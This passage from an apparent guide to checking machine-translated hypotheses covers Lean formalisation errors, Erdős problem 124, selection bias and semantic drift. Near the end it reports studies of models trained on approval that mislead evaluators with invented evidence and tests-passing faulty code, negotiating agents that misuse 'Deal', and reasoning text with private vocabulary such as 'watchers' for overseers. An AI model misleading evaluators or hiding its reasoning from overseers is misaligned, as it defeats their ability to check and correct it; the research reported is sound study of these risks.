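| Division by zero | The recovery rate was higher with the drug than without it | Recoveries divided by patients is higher with the drug | The trial had no untreated patients |

The last two rows depend on conventions in Lean. Its natural numbers have no negatives, so 5 − 8 equals 0, and a formula that tests for a difference of zero can accept unequal numbers of deaths. Lean also defines a number divided by zero as 0, so a control group with no patients has a recovery rate of 0, and a drug with a 70 per cent recovery rate counts as better. Python would stop with an error on the same division, which would alert the user to the problem.

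Translators can also reverse a condition by turning "if" into "only if", as readers sometimes do.

Dropping a condition when translating a hypothesis into code can reverse the result of a test. Suppose 20 patients start a course of treatment and 15 finish it. Fourteen of those 15 recover, and none of the other five do. The hypothesis is that 90 per cent of patients who finish the course recover, and the rival is that half of them do. If the code counts only the patients who finished, the likelihood of 14 recoveries in 15 is 0.343 under the hypothesis and 0.00046 under the rival, a Bayes factor of about 750 for the hypothesis. If the code drops the condition and counts all 20 patients, the likelihoods are 0.0089 and 0.0370, and the Bayes factor of 0.24 favours the rival by about four to one.

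In logic, "everyone who takes the drug recovers" is true wherever nobody takes the drug, and so is "nobody who takes the drug recovers". Logicians call such statements vacuously true. They can make a longer formula true when the claim it was meant to express is false. Suppose the hypothesis is that in most clinics everyone who takes the drug recovers. If nobody takes it in six of ten clinics, the formula is true even if the drug fails in the other four. A mathematical statement is also vacuous when its premises contradict one another, because no object satisfies them.

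The sentence can also be faulty before anyone translates it, and an accurate translation will preserve the fault. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a collection of mathematical problems written in Lean, sorts errors into three levels. At the lowest level, the translator misreads the source or the formal language, for instance by choosing the wrong quantifier. At the next, the source leaves out a condition that experts take for granted. A medical parallel is "the drug lowers blood pressure", which a cardiologist would never apply to patients whose pressure is already low. At the highest level, the source itself is wrong, or later papers have repeated a typing mistake.

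These errors are common even in collections that researchers rely on. miniF2F, a set of competition problems, is a standard test for AI systems that write proofs. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found errors in about 40 per cent of the miniF2F formal statements. Most of the problems had also been simplified, so a system could earn credit for proving something easier than the original.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) reports that an audit of miniF2F and four other collections found wrong quantifier scope, contradictory premises, truncated subtraction and division by zero. In two of the collections, truncated subtraction had silently changed the meaning of several statements. Mathematical problems are among the most exact statements in ordinary language, so a hypothesis about patients will probably be harder to translate.

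### The checks, from cheapest to dearest

Compiling is the first check because it takes almost no effort. The compiler rejects text that breaks the rules of the formal language, such as a formula that adds a patient to a percentage, but it accepts any well-formed text, whatever it means. The miniF2F statements had to compile before any system could attempt them, and about 40 per cent still contained an error.

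The compiler catches a larger share of some models' mistakes than of others'. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* classified by hand the failures of three models in translating the miniF2F problems. Wrong, missing or incomplete statements made up 57 per cent of failures for Kimina-Autoformalizer and 17.5 per cent for HERALD, both specialist translation models, and 6.5 per cent for o4-mini, a general model from OpenAI. Translations that did not compile were counted separately, so these percentages show how much of each model's failure a checker who relied on the compiler would miss. They don't rank the models by accuracy, because they are shares of each model's own failures.

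Next, the checker writes down test cases, decides from the sentence alone whether it is true of each, then runs the formula on them and compares the results. Ordinary cases seldom expose an error, so she should include one with no patients, one with a zero in every count, one with an exact tie and one in which everybody recovers. If a premise may be impossible to satisfy, she can also have a program try to derive a contradiction from the premises, which would show that no case satisfies them all.

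Tests are most useful when the checker has several candidate translations. Take "the majority of blocks is red" again.

| Arrangement | More than half are red | At least half are red | Red is the commonest colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 red, 1 blue | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 red, 2 blue | No | Yes | No |
| 3 red, 2 blue, 2 green | No | No | Yes |

All three translations give the same result for the arrangement with three red blocks and one blue block, so it can't help the checker choose between them. If the translations are equally probable, asking about either of the other two arrangements gives her 0.92 bits of information on average, and asking about both identifies the right translation. She can ask her readers about these two arrangements without showing them any code. If the readers disagree, the sentence is ambiguous and no single translation will match what all of them take it to mean.

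The Zendo system chose its experiments this way, calculating which arrangement would best divide the remaining candidate rules. It scored 6.55 with that method, 5.84 with random experiments, and 4.72 when a language model chose an experiment after reading the candidate rules. Finding the rule behind a game is a different task from choosing between translations, but the result suggests that a checker should compute where her candidate translations disagree instead of asking a model for a good test case.

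Two formulas can agree on every tested case and still differ on others, so the next check is to try to prove that they are equivalent, meaning that each follows from the other. If an expert has written a reference translation, a program can try to prove that the new formula is equivalent to it. *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024) introduced BEq+, a program of this kind that runs on ordinary processors. Its verdicts correlate strongly with those of human experts.

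An equivalence checker, which tries to prove that two formulas imply each other, needs limits on the proofs it can use. In standard logic, any two theorems imply each other, even if one is about prime numbers and the other about triangles, because a true conclusion follows from anything. A checker that could prove both theorems from scratch would therefore accept either as a translation of the other. Restricting it to small steps, such as rearranging terms, avoids this but makes it miss some equivalences, so a failed search for a proof is weak evidence that two formulas differ.

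Whether two statements about patients are equivalent often depends on how outcomes are recorded. "At least 80 of every 100 patients recover" and "at most 20 of every 100 patients do not recover" are equivalent if every record contains a yes or a no. If 78 patients are recorded as recovering, 10 as not recovering, and 12 leave the trial with no recorded outcome, only the second statement is true of the records.

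A working system rarely has a reference translation, because a sentence that an expert has already translated doesn't need translating again. The checker can have experts translate a random sample of sentences and use their translations to estimate the error rate. If the translator gets five of 50 wrong, the estimated error rate is 10 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 3 to 22 per cent.

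A reader without a reference translation can compare independent translations. The method in *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* samples many translations from a model, discards those that fail to compile and chooses one based on agreement among the rest. On ProofNet, a collection of university-level mathematics, it raised accuracy by up to 18.4 percentage points. Accuracy was still rising at 1,000 samples.

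Comparing translations helps only with errors that vary from one attempt to the next. If three translators are each right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, at least two of them are right about 90 per cent of the time. Samples from a single model are not independent. A model that takes "usually" to mean more than half the time will do so in nearly every sample, so taking more samples will not show whether that reading is correct. It is better to use models from different companies, ideally along with a human translator.

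Translating the formula back into words lets people who can't read code help check it. Someone who has not seen the original sentence, or a model in a fresh conversation, describes the formula in plain English, and the doctors judge whether the description matches the hypothesis. This works well for catching dropped conditions and wrong quantifiers. For example, the doctors can easily see that "One drug helps every patient" is not the claim they started with.

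Translating a formula back into words is a poor way to catch errors caused by library conventions. A describer will paraphrase a formula requiring that deaths on the drug minus deaths on the placebo equal 0 as "the two groups had the same number of deaths", which is what the original sentence meant. But if the library replaces negative differences with 0, the formula is also true when fewer patients died on the drug. The names in a formula can also mislead the describer. If a condition is named "completes_course", the describer may write that patients complete the course, even if the code only checks that they collected the first packet. The checker can replace the names with neutral labels and supply the definitions, much as Tobia's experiments replaced "vehicle" with an invented word. She can also ask for both a paraphrase and the cases in which the formula is true, including those with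 zeros and empty groups.

Human review comes last because it takes the most skilled time, and it isn't reliable enough to replace the earlier checks. For example, miniF2F had been a standard benchmark for several years before the 2025 re-examination found its errors. A reviewer who starts with the sentence tends to read its meaning into the formula. She should decide what the sentence implies for the awkward cases, then work them out again from the formula alone, and then compare the answers.

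A system that writes proofs can help with the review. If it proves a supposedly hard statement in a few lines, or disproves one that everybody believes, the statement may be mistranslated. Similarly, if a scorer gives a hypothesis a probability of 1 whatever data it receives, the translation may be wrong.

### Erdős problem 124

At the end of November 2025, Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, produced a Lean proof for a problem that had apparently been open for nearly 30 years. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a discussion among Lean users, Nguyễn (2025) asked whether the result was a big deal. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that someone who knew the problem first had to confirm that the Lean statement was correct.

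Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, left hundreds of problems in scattered papers. This one concerns numbers whose digits are all 0 or 1 when written in a particular base. For example, 31 is 1011 in base 3, 20 is 110 in base 4 and 49 is 100 in base 7. Together they add up to 100. The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of this kind, with at most one number from each base. The bases must be at least 3, all different, and satisfy

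1/(d₁ − 1) + 1/(d₂ − 1) + … + 1/(dᵣ − 1) ≥ 1

Bases 3, 4 and 7 only just qualify, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1.

Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124* gives two versions in Lean. Aristotle solved the version above, which *Erdős Problem 124* traces to a 1997 publication by Erdős. The other is a conjecture that Stefan Burr, Erdős, Ronald Graham and Wen-Ching Li published in 1996. It requires each number in the sum to be divisible by its base to the power k, where k is a whole number of at least 1, so the number must end in at least k zeros when written in that base. It also requires the bases to have no common factor.

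The difference matters because the 1997 version has a very short proof. A number with only the digits 0 and 1 in base d is a sum of different powers of d, counting 1 as a power. List all the powers of all the bases in increasing order. For 3, 4 and 7 the list begins 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27. By Brown's criterion, if such a list starts with 1 and no entry exceeds the sum of the earlier entries by more than 1, then every positive whole number is a sum of entries, each used at most once.

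To check the criterion, take any entry x above 1. The powers of d below x are 1, d, d² and so on up to some dᵐ⁻¹, where dᵐ is at least x. They add up to (dᵐ − 1)/(d − 1), which is at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). Adding this over all the bases gives at least

(x − 1) × [1/(d₁ − 1) + … + 1/(dᵣ − 1)]

The bracket is at least 1 by assumption, so the earlier entries add up to at least x − 1, and the criterion holds. The result covers every positive whole number, which goes beyond the question.

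This argument fails for the 1996 version. With k equal to 1, each base loses the power 1, so the guaranteed sum falls by the number of bases and may no longer reach x − 1. The list doesn't start with 1 either. The condition on common factors also becomes necessary. With bases 3, 6, 9, 12, 15 and 18, for example, every available power is a multiple of 3, so no sum can equal 1,000.

Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that collects Erdős's problems, confirmed that the proof correctly solved a problem Erdős had posed in at least one source. But he added that the original paper contained the harder question, which the proof did not appear to address. Bloom wondered whether Erdős had miswritten the problem in 1997 while thinking of the harder version, though he called this pure speculation. He also noted that the 1996 paper doesn't mention the easy argument, which is weak evidence that its authors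 had overlooked it. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, was firmer, saying that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis.

Most of the checks above would have passed this statement. It compiled, and according to the same article, Boris Alexeev, who ran Aristotle on the problem, considered it faithful to the website's version or slightly stronger. Independent translators working from the website would probably have agreed with him, and a translation back into words would have reproduced the website's text. The loss happened earlier, between two publications, so only someone who went back to the 1996 paper could find it. For a medical hypothesis, the checker should likewise compare the formula with the trial protocol or the doctor's original question, as well as with the generator's sentence.

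The episode helped mathematicians by drawing attention to the faulty wording. In the same discussion, Joseph Myers suggested running AI systems on the whole *Formal Conjectures* collection and reporting any badly translated statements they exposed. A few months later, in the Zulip Chat Archive (2026), he commented on a project whose graders had judged 137 AI solutions fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct. He wrote that formal proofs could help separate those two groups but could help much less in deciding whether the results were interesting.

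### The words inside the formula

Number theory suits formalisation because words such as "base" and "divisible" have agreed definitions. The hypothesis "More than 65 per cent of patients recover within four weeks" has an exact threshold and period, but its formula contains a predicate, recovers(x), which is true of some patients and false of others. Lean can prove theorems about this predicate without any information about illness. In a program, the predicate usually refers to a column of the trial's records.

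Suppose the column contains "yes" for any patient without symptoms on day 28. In the trial with 14 recoveries among 20 patients, the probability that the true rate is above 65 per cent was 0.64, assuming every rate was equally probable beforehand. Now suppose three of the 14 fell ill again on day 35 and the doctor doesn't count them as recovered. Although the code, threshold and arithmetic are all correct, the same calculation gives 0.16 for the 11 recoveries she would count.

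The designers can define the predicate more precisely, for example as a symptom score below 10 on day 28 and again on day 56. But whoever fills in the symptom questionnaire still has to interpret words such as "tired" and "often". Each definition replaces one word with others that are easier to agree on, and the process stops when people no longer disagree about which cases fit.

Even this does not work for some predicates. Piriyakulkij and colleagues also built a shopping assistant that asks questions to work out which product a customer wants. Python generally can't compute whether a shampoo fits a customer's answer, so for this task the system uses a language model to rate how well the two agree. A medical scorer could use a language model in the same way to rate how well a patient's notes fit the word "recovered", but the model would then apply its own reading of the word, which the formula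 was meant to remove.

The checker can test a predicate the same way as a whole sentence. She gives the doctors short patient histories without the trial's codes. One patient is free of symptoms but relapses a week later, another feels well only while taking painkillers, and a third recovers from the illness but dies in a car accident on day 20. The doctors mark who recovered, and she compares their answers with the column the program reads.

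## Correcting for hypotheses chosen because they sound plausible

So far the checker has tested one hypothesis at a time, but a system that writes its own hypotheses usually tries many and reports only the one with the highest score. A hypothesis can score highest because it fits the evidence well, or because the scorer interprets it more generously than the doctors do.

People also select sentences. A researcher keeps the hypothesis that convinces her, and a company trains its model to write answers that people approve of. Both processes can favor a sentence because it is persuasive, not only because it is true.

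### How a search widens the gap

For each candidate sentence, let S be the log-likelihood of the evidence on the scorer's reading, F the log-likelihood on the reader's reading, and G the meaning gap between them. By the definition of the gap,

S = F + G

The program ranks sentences by S, but the doctor needs a sentence with a high F.

Suppose the generator writes 100 candidates, and that F and G vary independently across them, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 nat. Suppose also that the average gap is zero. The standard deviation of S is then √2, or 1.41 nats. The highest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the candidate with the highest S scores about 3.55 nats above the mean. F and G contribute equally to the spread of S, so on average each accounts for half of that difference. The top candidate's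 expected gap is therefore 1.77 nats, although the average across all candidates is zero.

Adding 1.77 nats multiplies a Bayes factor by 5.9. If the evidence favours the winning sentence by 2 to 1 on the doctor's reading, the scorer's output will be nearly 12 to 1. From even prior odds, she sees a posterior probability of 0.92 when her own reading supports 0.67.

When the two spreads differ, the formula is

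expected gap of the winner = m × σ_G² / √(σ_F² + σ_G²)

where σ_F and σ_G are the standard deviations of F and G, and m is the expected highest value among n draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With both spreads at 1 nat, it gives these values.

| Candidates tried | m | Winner's expected gap in nats | The same gap as a factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
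| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.72 | 15 |

The gap grows slowly with the number of candidates and depends more on how much the scorer's misreadings vary. With 100 candidates, halving σ_G to 0.5 cuts the winner's expected gap to 0.56 nats. Doubling σ_G to 2 raises the gap to 4.5 nats and shrinks the winner's lead on the doctor's reading to 1.1 nats.

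Real candidates are rarely independent. One model working from one prompt writes many near-copies, so 100 sentences may be equivalent to 20 independent ones. The gaps may not follow a normal distribution either. Suppose the scorer reads 99 per cent of sentences exactly as the doctors do but misreads the rest, giving each of those a gap of 5 nats. A search over 100 candidates then picks a misread sentence about 63 per cent of the time. The winner's expected lead on the doctors' reading falls from about 1.4 nats with ten candidates to 1.1 with 100, because a longer search is more likely to include a misread sentence.

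Bengio and colleagues describe this danger as Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In their example, an apocryphal nail factory made tiny, useless nails when its quota was set by number and huge, useless ones when it was set by weight.

A checker should test the winning sentence itself, because measuring the gap on a random sample of candidates would miss the problem. In the example with normal spreads, the sample's average gap would be close to zero. In the example with rare misreadings, a random sample of 20 candidates would include no misread sentence 82 per cent of the time.

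### The probability of a sentence and the probability that it is true

A language model learns to predict text. The probability it gives a sentence estimates how likely someone is to write that sentence in that context, which can be very different from the probability that the sentence is true.

A language model's most probable sentence may not report the most probable outcome, partly because several sentences can report the same fact. Suppose a drug has a 70 per cent chance of working, and writers have ten equally common ways to report success but only one to report failure. A model that perfectly matches their writing gives each success sentence a probability of 7 per cent and the failure sentence 30 per cent, so its most probable sentence reports failure.

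Writers also choose what to report. If half of all drugs work, and researchers publish 90 per cent of the successes but only 30 per cent of the failures, 75 per cent of the published results will be successes. Training a model on more of these papers would make it more certain that 75 per cent of drugs work, without moving its estimate closer to the true 50 per cent.

Bengio and colleagues give the same kind of reason for keeping the two probabilities apart in their 2025 paper. If the sentence "AI will never surpass humans" appears in the training data, that shows only that someone wrote it. Telling a model to make only true statements doesn't solve the problem, because people given that instruction sometimes lie or make mistakes, and the model has learned from what people write. Keeping the probabilities apart also makes it possible to calculate how likely it is that every step of an argument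 is true. If each of three steps has a 0.9 chance of being true given the steps before it, there is a 0.73 chance that all three are true. Multiplying the probabilities of the words would give a much smaller number that depends on the argument's length and style.

Their design treats X as one possible cause of "someone wrote X", alongside others such as the writer's intentions. As a shorter-term measure, they propose training existing language models to convert a passage into statements that can be true or false, and then working with the probabilities of those statements.

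Both kinds of selection can confuse the probability that people would say a sentence with the probability that it is true. The generator proposes sentences that people are likely to write, and a scorer that uses token probabilities partly rewards familiar phrasing. Human approval of a hypothesis shows that someone would call it true. A hypothesis can do well on all of these measures and still be false.

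### Labels that scored well and described badly

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) reports an early large test of machine-written hypotheses. GPT-4 wrote a short label, such as "days of the week", for each neuron in the language model GPT-2. A neuron is a unit in the model that produces a number, its activation, for each token of text. GPT-4 then used only the label to predict the neuron's activations on some text, and the label's score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

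OpenAI's summary of the work reports labels for all 307,200 neurons. Most of the labels scored poorly, but more than 1,000 scored at least 0.8. The researchers could raise scores by asking GPT-4 for possible counterexamples and revising the labels, which amounts to searching longer.

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues took 300 of the labels that scored at least 0.8 and tested whether each neuron responded to everything its label covered and to nothing else. For each neuron, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that the label covered and put them into sentences. The researchers also searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the label covered them.

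Only 64 per cent of the text that the labels covered activated the neurons (the precision), and the labels covered only 50 per cent of the text that activated them (the recall). For example, the neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" but not to "Thursday". Random labels did far worse, so the good scores carried some information. But among the 300 labels, those with higher scores did no better on the stricter test (the correlation was −0.1). A weak correlation is unsurprising, though, when every score lies between 0.8 and 1.

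The original score used only ten extracts, five in which the neuron was most active and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that responds only to "2000" but is labelled "years 2000 and 2001". The mistake affects the score only if at least one of the five random extracts contains "2001". If one extract in 1,000 contains it, the chance of this happening is about 0.5 per cent. EleutherAI, a research group, also argues that this scoring method favours labels that are too broad. For example, a neuron that responds to "stop" only after "don't" or "won't" could be labelled "the word stop".

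The labels are also ambiguous to people. More than 30 per cent contain the phrase "related to", and Huang and colleagues ask whether "pizza and related food items" covers all Italian food or only pizza toppings. They left ambiguous sentences out of their test, so a person relying on the labels could be wrong more often than they measured. They also tested only the top-scoring labels, so we cannot tell how much of the error came from selecting by score. GPT-2 is a small, old model, and Huang and colleagues caution against extending their results directly to newer designs.

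### Prompts that read like a different task

In *Prompt Waywardness* (2021), Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues created this mismatch on purpose. They studied continuous prompts, which are lists of numbers that a program places before a model's input and adjusts until the model does a task well. To interpret such a prompt, a researcher can replace each part with the word whose internal representation is closest.

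The researchers trained prompts for five classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review was positive, on a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. Training rewarded each prompt for doing its task and for staying close to an unrelated text, which was either one of 32 instructions for other tasks or one of 30 random sentences. On film reviews, accuracy fell only from 92.4 to 91.9 per cent, while the words read off the prompt overlapped with the unrelated text by 98 per cent. Across the five tasks, the overlap was generally about 94 per cent or more and the relative loss of accuracy about 2 per cent or less, although one task did somewhat worse on both.

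The effect was stronger in larger models and with longer prompts. With prompts of four tokens, the researchers struggled to get the overlap above 60 per cent.

This result applies to a system that adjusts numbers inside a model and then presents the nearest words as its hypothesis, and not directly to a sentence that a model reads as ordinary words. Khashabi and colleagues trained for the mismatch, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary search would produce such misleading prompts. But it does show that even when a hypothesis performs well and is readable, its words may not describe what the system is doing.

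### Training on approval

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate the model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to imitate their ratings, and training adjusts the first model to earn higher ratings. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this training makes wrong answers harder to spot.

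The researchers used two-choice questions about long passages, and programming problems. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on judgements of that task and the other on general preferences between chatbots' answers. For programming, the reward was for passing the two easiest tests of each program. They then gave human evaluators 250 questions from each task, with three minutes to judge an answer about a passage or ten minutes to judge a program. The evaluators did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

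The table shows how often evaluators made the wrong judgement and how often they accepted a wrong answer.

| Task and reward | Wrong judgements, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, but the models' accuracy barely improved. When answering questions, the trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed the simple tests that evaluators wrote.

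An evaluator's approval therefore became weaker evidence. Suppose evaluators accept 80 per cent of correct answers. If they also accept 41.0 per cent of wrong ones, approval has a Bayes factor of about 2 in favour of the answer being correct. If they accept 65.1 per cent of wrong ones, the Bayes factor is about 1.2, and approval raises the probability that an answer is correct from 0.5 to only 0.55.

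In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll challenged the study. They found that the reward models for the question task received the question, the two answers and the argument but not the passage, so the models could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The program had also cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's assessment, 86 to 88 per cent of examples lacked the information needed to answer. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the models learned to give the same letter, A or B, about 98 per cent of the time.

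They then repeated the experiment with the general reward model and a newer language model, and gave both models the full passages. The model's accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent as its reward increased. When they kept the newer language model but again hid the passages from the reward model and cut them short for the language model, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

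Wen and colleagues limited the information because human judges in an earlier study had not seen the whole passage either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other aids, and that the 2024 paper doesn't mention the restriction. They did not repeat the human study or test the task-specific reward model. For programming, they showed only that the program had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. They accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people.

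The 2024 results still show that evaluators under time pressure accept persuasive wrong answers, but the re-analysis makes those results much weaker evidence that ordinary training produces such answers. The re-analysis suggests that the danger is greatest when the judge cannot check a claim and the model cannot work out the truth. A doctor who approves or rejects "the drug usually works" without seeing the trial records is in much the same position as the reward model without the passage. If doctors' approval will decide which hypotheses are kept, the doctors need the records and enough time to use them.

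### Corrections, and what gets past them

The checker can have a second model score the winning sentence. In the example with 100 candidates, if the second scorer's misreadings are independent of the first's, its score for the winner will be about 1.77 nats above average instead of 3.55, and the drop of 1.77 nats estimates the gap. But models trained on similar text probably share many misreadings. If the two scorers' gaps have a correlation of 0.8, the second score still includes 1.42 nats of the gap and the drop is only 0.35. The checker should therefore use a model from a different developer and keep its scores out of the search, because a score that helped choose the winner is no longer an independent check.

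Scoring paraphrases of the winning hypothesis, as in the paraphrase test, catches one that won because its phrasing matched the evidence, but it doesn't catch a misreading that persists across paraphrases. For example, a scorer that takes "usually" to mean more than half the time will probably read "in most patients" the same way.

Scoring the winning sentence on cases the search never used shows whether it won by luck. Suppose chance patterns in the data add a third term to the score, with the same spread as F and G. With 100 candidates, real fit, gap and luck then each contribute an average of 1.45 nats to the winner's lead. Scoring the sentence on new patients removes the luck but leaves the gap, because the scorer still reads the sentence the same way. The gap can even grow with more patients. For the two readings of "usually", it was 1.26 nats after 14 successes in 20 and about 7.1 after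 140 in 200.

To find the gap, the checker needs doctors to judge the new cases. She should choose some cases from everything the sentence covers, as Huang and colleagues did, because a random sample of existing records may contain no example of a rare mistake. If she rejects a winning hypothesis and tests the next one on the same cases, those cases gradually become part of the search, so she should keep a final set to use only once.

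The doctors should not know the scores, because a doctor who sees "92 per cent" beside a sentence may look for a reading that makes the number sensible. The checker can mix the winning sentence with some rejected candidates, remove any supporting argument, and ask the doctors to apply each sentence to cases before they say whether they believe it. A persuasive sentence can still mislead doctors who don't see its score. Wen and colleagues' evaluators did not know which model had written an answer and earned twice as much for a correct judgement on the questions, but the trained model still misled them. Doctors who share a false belief about a drug will also approve a sentence that repeats it, even without seeing a score.

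Finally, the system should record how many candidate sentences it tried, because the count affects how impressive a Bayes factor is. If the rival hypothesis is true, a sentence written before the data arrived has at most a one in 20 chance of reaching a Bayes factor of 20. Among 100 such sentences, up to five could reach it on average.

The number of candidates can also be used to correct the prior. Suppose that exactly one of 100 candidates is true and that all are equally probable at first. The selected candidate then has a prior probability of 0.01 instead of 0.5. If the evidence is 12 times as probable under that candidate as under the others taken together, its posterior probability is 0.11 instead of 0.92. This calculation corrects too much when candidates overlap, since "the drug usually works" and "the drug works in most patients" can both be true.

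The checker can combine the count with gaps measured on a random sample of candidates. She gets σ_G from the sample and the spread of S from the scores, and uses the formula to estimate the winner's gap. The estimate will be too low if the sample misses a rare, severe misreading, so it does not replace testing the winner with the doctors.

A record can also omit attempts. A model may generate and discard a dozen sentences in its reasoning before it outputs one. A developer may rewrite the generator's prompt until the output looks sensible, and a researcher may publish only one hypothesis from a list of 50. The system should log each revision and prompt change along with the sentences it scored. If the log is incomplete, the checker should treat the number of logged attempts as a minimum.

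## Watching for words whose meaning changes

Further training can change how the scorer interprets a sentence, which the checker has so far treated as fixed. If a developer updates the system in June, its threshold for "the drug usually works" may differ from the one the checker measured in March, even though the sentence and the doctors are the same. This is semantic drift, a change in how a word is used while its form stays the same.

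### Why rewarding success leaves meanings free

Suppose a developer trains a generator and a scorer together. The generator is given some trial records and writes a hypothesis. The scorer is given only the hypothesis and predicts how new patients will do, and both are rewarded when the prediction is right. If the generator began to write "usually" for drugs that seldom work, and the scorer learned to read the word that way, the predictions would be as accurate as before, so the reward would be just as high.

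Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, studied a small version of this problem. A sender sees an object with five properties, each with five possible values, and sends five words to a receiver, which has to reconstruct the object. The researchers assign each of the 25 values its own word in advance. But there are about 1.6 × 10²⁵ ways to pair the words with the values, and the sender and receiver would score perfectly with any of them, as long as both used the same one. The researchers first trained the two on correct examples, which brought them close to the intended pairing. When they then trained them only on the reconstruction task, the receiver ended up getting more properties right than the sender had named correctly, so it was sometimes recovering the right value from the wrong word.

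### Early cases and three kinds of drift

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained a program to imitate 5,808 negotiations in which people divided up books, hats and balls. They then let it practise for points against a copy of itself. When both copies kept learning, their language diverged from human language. The researchers therefore froze one copy and gave the other one update on the human dialogues after every four updates on scoring points.

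People could negotiate with the resulting system, but its best-scoring version had a habit of opening messages with "I agree" or "Deal" and then making a counter-offer, which frustrated its human partners. Lewis and colleagues suggest it had learned from the human data that such messages tend to come at the end of a negotiation, when partners rarely bargain further. The system had come to use "Deal" to get its own offer accepted, even when rejecting its partner's.

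*Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) gives a clear example of a word changing meaning. One program translated French image captions into English, a second translated that English into German, and the researchers rewarded the pair only for the German. On BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a human translation, the German rose from 16.30 to 24.51 while the English fell from 27.18 to 12.38. One trained French-to-English program used "punk" for "child" in 15 of the 35 test captions whose human English version contains "child". In the examples shown, its partner translated "punk" as "kind", the German for child. The training data didn't link the two words, so the pair had acquired the new use during training.

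Lee and colleagues then added a reward for text to which an English language model assigns high probability. The English improved a good deal, but this reward only checks that a sentence looks like English. They illustrate the weakness with an invented case in which "democracy is a political system" is used to mean "2 elephants and 1 lion". They also tried rewarding English that a separate program could match to the right photograph. With both rewards, they found no more cases like "punk".

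*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) distinguishes three kinds of drift and gives a measure for each. In the paper, a speaker describes one of two cartoon scenes, and a listener has to pick the one described.

- In structural drift the sentences stop being grammatical, as in "it is camping camping camping". The measure is how probable an ordinary language model finds the sentence.
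- In semantic drift a sentence no longer fits what it describes. One speaker used "tree" for the ground. The measure is how probable the sentence is as a caption for the scene.
- In pragmatic drift a person takes the message differently from the way the speaker's partner takes it. The measure is the partner's success rate minus the success rate of people who receive the same messages.

The table gives success rates on the harder pairs of scenes, where guessing scores 0.50.

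| How the speaker learned | Listener trained with it | People |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only, with no human language | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Human captions only | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Human captions, then reward | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| The same, with a penalty for leaving the original model | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Reward for choosing among a frozen captioner's sentences | 0.83 | 0.86 |

In the third row, training for success made the speaker worse at communicating with people, while the listener's score went up.

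Lazaridou and colleagues then ruled out bad English by letting the speaker choose only among captions that people had written for the scene. People picked the right scene 92 per cent of the time, and the trained listener 88 per cent. When training could also adjust how both programs processed images, the listener reached 96 per cent and people fell to 88. In one round the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both scenes. A person could only guess, but the listener picked correctly. The researchers suggest that the speaker and listener had come to use the caption to mean something more, perhaps that the hat was yellow or that the picture was darker.

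People lost only four points in that experiment, so the harm was mild. But every sentence was true and grammatical, and this kind of drift is the hardest to find in a hypothesis. A doctor will notice "drug drug works", and comparing her verdicts on cases with the scorer's will reveal whether the scorer takes "usually" to mean "seldom". But she may find nothing wrong with a sentence that is true as she reads it and also carries a private signal between the generator and the scorer.

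### Odd words in reasoning text

Developers often train models that reason in writing by rewarding correct final answers. The reasoning is a text bottleneck to the extent that information must pass through it to reach the answer. The same network writes and reads the words, so training can change how it writes and how it reads at the same time, as it can for a speaker and listener trained together.

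Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a study with OpenAI, tested models for covert rule-breaking and found strange vocabulary in their reasoning. The technology news site The Decoder reported that "illusions", "marinade", "overshadow" and "vantage" appeared there far more often than in general web text. Some of the unusual terms had fairly stable meanings. "Watchers", for instance, often stood for human overseers. The meanings of "illusions" and "overshadow" changed from one use to another, in phrases such as "disclaim illusions". In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, read out a passage containing the words "disclaim overshadow intangible" and asked whether anyone could tell from it what the model had done.

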